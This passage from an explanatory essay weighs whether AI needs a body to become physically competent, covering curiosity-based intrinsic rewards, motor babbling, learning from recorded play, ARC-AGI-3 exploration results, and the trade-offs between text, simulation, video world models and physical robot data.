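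Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports a more pessimistic view from a robot conference in Beijing in August 2026. Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the chip company Moore Threads, said models for robots were at least five years behind language models. Most VLAs have about 7 billion parameters, while language models reached hundreds of billions years ago. Recordings of physical work are also much scarcer than text. Experts at the conference thought large-scale use of robots could be three to eight years away.

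Zhang's company sells the kind of chips that larger robot models would need, but the facts about size and data are a good reason to expect slow progress from VLAs. They are a weaker reason to expect slow progress from general models, which get most of their ability from text and images and can then try to apply it to a robot. Zhang also spoke ten days before Astra was released. Both views could be right if general models soon learn to use many robots passably but robots that work dependably are still years away.

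### What a body might still teach

The models' progress on these tests counts against the strong claim that a system without a body can't become physically competent. Models that learned mostly from text and images can now control unfamiliar robots, sometimes better than models trained on robot recordings. The remaining failures don't yet support the claim, because many come from slow responses or missing sensors.

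Fitting the puzzle piece is the best candidate for a skill that bodily experience teaches and text does not. It depends on feeling where the piece catches and pushing a little differently, which people rarely put into words. 虎嗅网 blames the failures on the model's weak control of contact and force. Researchers could test this by having people steer the same arm through the same camera. If people fitted the piece most of the time, the arm would be capable of the task and the model would lack the skill. If they failed as often as Astra did, the robot would need a better sense of touch before anyone could tell whether the model's lack of bodily experience mattered.

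## Training methods that imitate play and exploration

A developer who wanted to learn from play and babbling could give a machine a body, or could copy only the way young animals learn. Young animals try things without being told to, notice the results and move on when there is little left to find out. A program can do the same in any environment that reacts to it, and researchers have been writing algorithms for this since about 1990.

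### Rewarding surprise

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. A program that has to find its way out of a maze gets nothing until it reaches the exit, so at first it can't tell a good move from a bad one. An *intrinsic reward* fills this gap with a signal that the program computes for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

total reward = external reward + *β* × intrinsic reward,

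where *β* sets how much exploring counts compared with the task.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version in 1991, which rewards surprise:

1. A *world model*, a learned model of what will happen next, predicts the next observation from the current one and the action the program is about to take.
2. The program acts and records what it observes.
3. It receives the reward *r* = |predicted next observation − actual next observation|².
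4. The training program uses the same error to improve the world model, so the same event earns less next time.

If the program predicts a brightness of 0.2 and observes 0.9, its reward is the squared error, 0.7² = 0.49. Once it has learned to predict 0.8, the same observation gives a reward of only 0.01.

In 2017 Deepak Pathak and three colleagues trained a program on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game, only a reward for its own prediction errors, and it learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level. One reason this can work is that dying sends the player back to the start, which the program already predicts well, so dying earns little reward. To keep the reward from depending on things the program couldn't affect, such as drifting clouds, the researchers trained the network that summarised each picture to work out which action the program had taken between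 two pictures. Animals solve a similar problem when they separate the effects of their own movements from other changes.

A year later Yuri Burda and three colleagues used a related reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must get past several traps before scoring anything. Standard methods scored close to zero. Their program had no body and worked only with the screen image and a few buttons. With the intrinsic reward, it averaged about 8,000 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player.

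### Why noise is a trap

If the maze contains a television showing random static, nobody can predict the picture, so the error stays high and the program earns a large reward for as long as it watches. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a program that follows the 1991 rule explores such an environment no better than one that moves at random.

Schmidhuber's other proposal from 1991 rewards *learning progress*, meaning the fall in the error rather than the error itself. Here is an invented example, in which the program looks at the static and at a toy five times each:

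| Visit | Error on static | Error on toy | Progress on static | Progress on toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |

A program rewarded for its prediction error always chooses the static, because the static's error stays at 1.0 and the toy's is never that high. A program rewarded for reducing its error gets nothing from the static and a total of 0.5 from the toy, as the toy's error falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If the error then stays at 0.3, the reward stops and the program should look for something else, much as a child drops a toy that has become boring.

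Real noise complicates this because the program's prediction error varies. If the static gives an error of 1.3 on one visit and 0.7 on the next, the program appears to have made progress of 0.6. Hou and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would have made in the same situation. The reward is the logarithm of this expected error minus the logarithm of the current one. For static, the two are equal on average, so the rewards cancel out over time. In a three-dimensional maze with noise, their program explored more than programs with rival rewards did, and it also scored higher in Atari games.

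Learning progress has also worked in a physical robot. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and two colleagues put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat, with things to bite and knock and another robot that answered its sounds. According to *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), the program divided the possible situations and movements into regions and measured how fast its error was falling in each. The robot began with jumbled movements, then concentrated on one kind at a time, and later bit the things it could bite and knocked the things it could knock. The researchers had chosen the toys and the small set of movements but had not programmed that order. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) extends the approach by calculating a robot's curiosity from errors in its vision as well as in its world model.

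People may do something similar. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ten and others in which people who were free to explore kept track of how fast they were improving.

### Learning what one's own body does

A robot that goes through motor babbling learns about itself in four steps:

1. It sends random commands to its motors.
2. It records where its hand ended up each time.
3. A network learns from these pairs to predict the result of any command.
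4. The robot uses the pairs in the other direction, to find a command that will put its hand where it wants it.

Trying random commands becomes impractical as a robot arm gains joints. If each joint has ten settings, an arm with two joints has 100 combinations, but an arm with seven has 10 million, which would take 116 days to try at one per second. In 2010 Matthias Rolf, Jochen Steil and Michael Gienger made simulated robots reach for particular places from the start and learn from where the hand actually went. The robots then practised only useful movements, and the method worked for arms with up to 50 joints. The same advantage may explain why it helps babies to swipe at toys as well as flail.

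Engineers can usually calculate how a rigid arm moves, so motor babbling is most useful when they don't know the body well or when it changes. In 2006 Josh Bongard and two colleagues built a four-legged robot that inferred its own shape from how it tilted when it moved. When they shortened one of its legs, it revised its model of itself and found another way of walking. Ter Haar and colleagues take the benefits of motor babbling for robots as evidence that its principles depend only partly on whether the learner is alive. A program in an unfamiliar game can likewise press each key to find out what it does.

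### A simulated mouth

In *Learning to Produce Syllabic Speech Sounds via Reward-Modulated Neural Plasticity*, Anne Warlaumont and Megan Finnegan tested whether reward could turn random mouth movements into syllables. They connected 1,000 simulated nerve cells to a simulated vocal tract through one group of cells that closed the jaw and lips and another that opened them. Random input kept the cells active. Every second the model made a sound, and another program rated how much it would stand out to a listener. Sounds that alternate between consonants and vowels tend to stand out more.

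When a sound's rating exceeded a threshold, the model received a reward, which strengthened the connections that had just been active. Whenever at least three of the last ten sounds had earned a reward, the threshold rose slightly, so the model had to improve to keep earning rewards. After two simulated hours, or 7,200 sounds, it produced about two syllables per sound, up from less than one.

Warlaumont and Finnegan ran yoked controls, which got rewards at the same moments as a trained model whatever sound they had just made. The controls did not improve, so the learning depended on the link between sound and reward. Held and Hein wanted the same comparison with their kittens, but a control kitten could get bored or stop looking, a problem that simulated controls avoid.

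The model learned only to move its jaw more and to hold its mouth more nearly closed. It controlled only the jaw and lips, as one movement, while the tongue and voice box stayed fixed. The program that rated the sounds used filters derived from recorded speech, so the reward already favoured speech-like sounds. With stronger muscles, the model produced many syllables from the first minute, before it had learned anything.

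Clément Moulin-Frier and colleagues built a more abstract model that used a form of curiosity to choose which sounds to aim for. It learned to use its voice, then to make vowels, then to combine consonants and vowels, roughly the order in which infants learn. Both models used a detailed simulation of a mouth rather than a physical one.

### Robots that learn from somebody else's play

Many robots learn by copying demonstrations, and small mistakes then add up. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance at each step of straying from what its teacher did. Over 100 steps, the chance that it strays at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Once it strays, it is in a situation the teacher never got into, so it has no example of what to do next. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes one remedy, DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert then labels the right action for the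 situations the learner reached. In this case, the learner's own actions lead to training examples that watching an expert would not supply.

Another remedy is to record play. In 2019 Corey Lynch and colleagues at Google let people do whatever they liked with a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door and a block. The researchers then took stretches of the recordings, treated the last moment of each as a goal, and trained a network to make the movements that had led to it. The recordings needed no labels, because any stretch of play ends in a state that can serve as a goal.

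One network trained on records of people playing succeeded in an average of 85.5 per cent of attempts at 18 tasks, compared with 70.3 per cent for separate networks each trained on demonstrations of one task. It also tended to try again after a failure, probably because the records included people's mistakes and retries, which expert demonstrations leave out. However, the curiosity came from the people and the robot only learned from the records, so the experiment is better evidence for varied training data than for letting the learner play.

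### Games without instructions

The best recent test of exploration by programs is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games rely on some knowledge that babies acquire early, for example that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals.

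The designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random, a kind of babbling, for up to a million steps to make sure that no level after the introductory one could be solved by luck.

Players score higher by using fewer actions. According to *Schema* (2026), credit for a level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the player's, squared, up to a maximum of 1.15, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 earns (20/40)² = 0.25. In a game with six levels, weighted 1 to 6, a player who finishes only the first three can score at most 6/21, or 29 per cent.

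When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and ARC Prize (2026) put frontier AI's score at 0.26 per cent. The current ARC Prize results list GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

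Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.7 per cent that way, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect with an earlier model. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports standard set-up scores of 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, and 70.3 per cent for Astra. Most of the shortfall in the standard set-up therefore comes from the model losing track of what it has found out, and a body would not help with that.

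Some successful programs explore more like scientists than babies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open language model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. It tested guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. Without a learned exploration policy, it scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard.

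Reasoning also replaced some trial and error. In the standard set-up, Astra's run cost about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort but $26,000 at the maximum, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more.

A curiosity reward can be based on learning progress, which is how much better a learner predicts an event after learning from it. This is hard to apply to a language model playing a game, because the model learns from the record of the game in its context, without any change to its network. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) finds that, in general, such a learner's prediction errors can't supply this reward, because the calculation requires it to predict events it has already seen. The model could copy the answer from the record, so it would seem to have learned a lot even from random static. One alternative is to measure whether its predictions of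 later events improve.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that a system without a body can explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently. They are weaker evidence about where that ability came from. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that companies' models had trained on large numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier tests, and 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public. If models practised on similar games, their ability to explore came partly from exploring, though only on a screen.

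The games also have a fixed way to win, so they don't test whether a program can invent a worthwhile problem, as children do when they play. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes an older proposal for an "artificial scientist" that keeps inventing its own questions and earns rewards for surprising answers. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is meant to test for new ideas.

### Where the experience should come from

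Developers who agree that machines should learn from more than text still disagree about what else machines need. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on text, images and digital tasks. Others favour simulated worlds, video or physical robots, and Google DeepMind works on all three.

The best-known advocates of world models are Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, and Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs in San Francisco. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes both. Li wrote that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. LeCun wants a model that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Neither definition requires a body, but LeCun's requires data that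 link actions to results, which ordinary video lacks.

In 2024 LeCun roughly estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much visual data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. He assumed about 16,000 waking hours and two million nerve fibres from the eyes, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and more data is not necessarily more useful. The calculation also supports training on video, since it counts what the child sees but not what the child does.

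V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there, is a good test of the idea. It trained on more than a million hours of video, about as much as 60 children see in their first four years. Meta then trained it on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms and the commands they received. To move an object, the system was given a picture of the goal, predicted the results of many possible movements, carried out the one that it predicted would bring it closest to the goal, and repeated the process. Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The system needed some data about acting, but very little compared with the video, and it could learn from actions directed by people instead of its own.

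Simulation gives robots far more practice than they could get in the real world. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It varied the simulated friction, sizes and weights at random so that the real hand would seem like another variation. The real hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts with moderate scrambles and 20 per cent with the hardest. A child needs far less experience, but simulated experience is easy to generate. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, points out that small errors in friction, weight, stiffness or contact can still make a robot fail in reality.

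Training on physical robots avoids that problem, but an hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and usually a person's too. In November 2025 the company Generalist reported 270,000 hours of recordings of physical work. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 135 years to record that much, yet it is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the hours used to train OpenAI's robot hand.

| Source of experience | Main advocates | Cost of more | Largest scale mentioned here | Transfer to the physical world |
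|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and digital tasks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Low where a computer can check the answer | Much of the text people have published | Improving quickly, but weak at contact and fast control |
| Simulation | Nvidia, many robotics laboratories | Low per hour, but building an accurate simulator is slow | 13,000 years for one skill | Fails when the simulated physics is wrong |
| World models from video | LeCun, Li | Low, since the video exists | Over a million hours | Promising for simple handling after a little robot data |
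| Physical robots | Generalist, Physical Intelligence | High | 270,000 hours | Best on familiar tasks, often poor when objects or instructions change |

Researchers increasingly combine these methods. Lorica describes work by roboticist Ken Goldberg's group, which gave a general AI model a standard physics engine and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The model built a simulation of the task, which AI agents used to improve the robot's program before running it on the real robot. This required no learned world model, and Lorica concludes that companies developing world models now have to show what those models add.

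In one trial, the real robot pushed the bar over because the model could not reliably infer the bar's mass from the video. A gentle push would have revealed the mass, though a person could also have weighed the bar and typed in the number.

Physical trials are still the slow part. At Ambi Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, AI agents analysed 500 events from the company's machines and developed three possible improvements in about ten hours. The company then spent ten days testing them in customers' warehouses. One raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and the other two made the robots slower.
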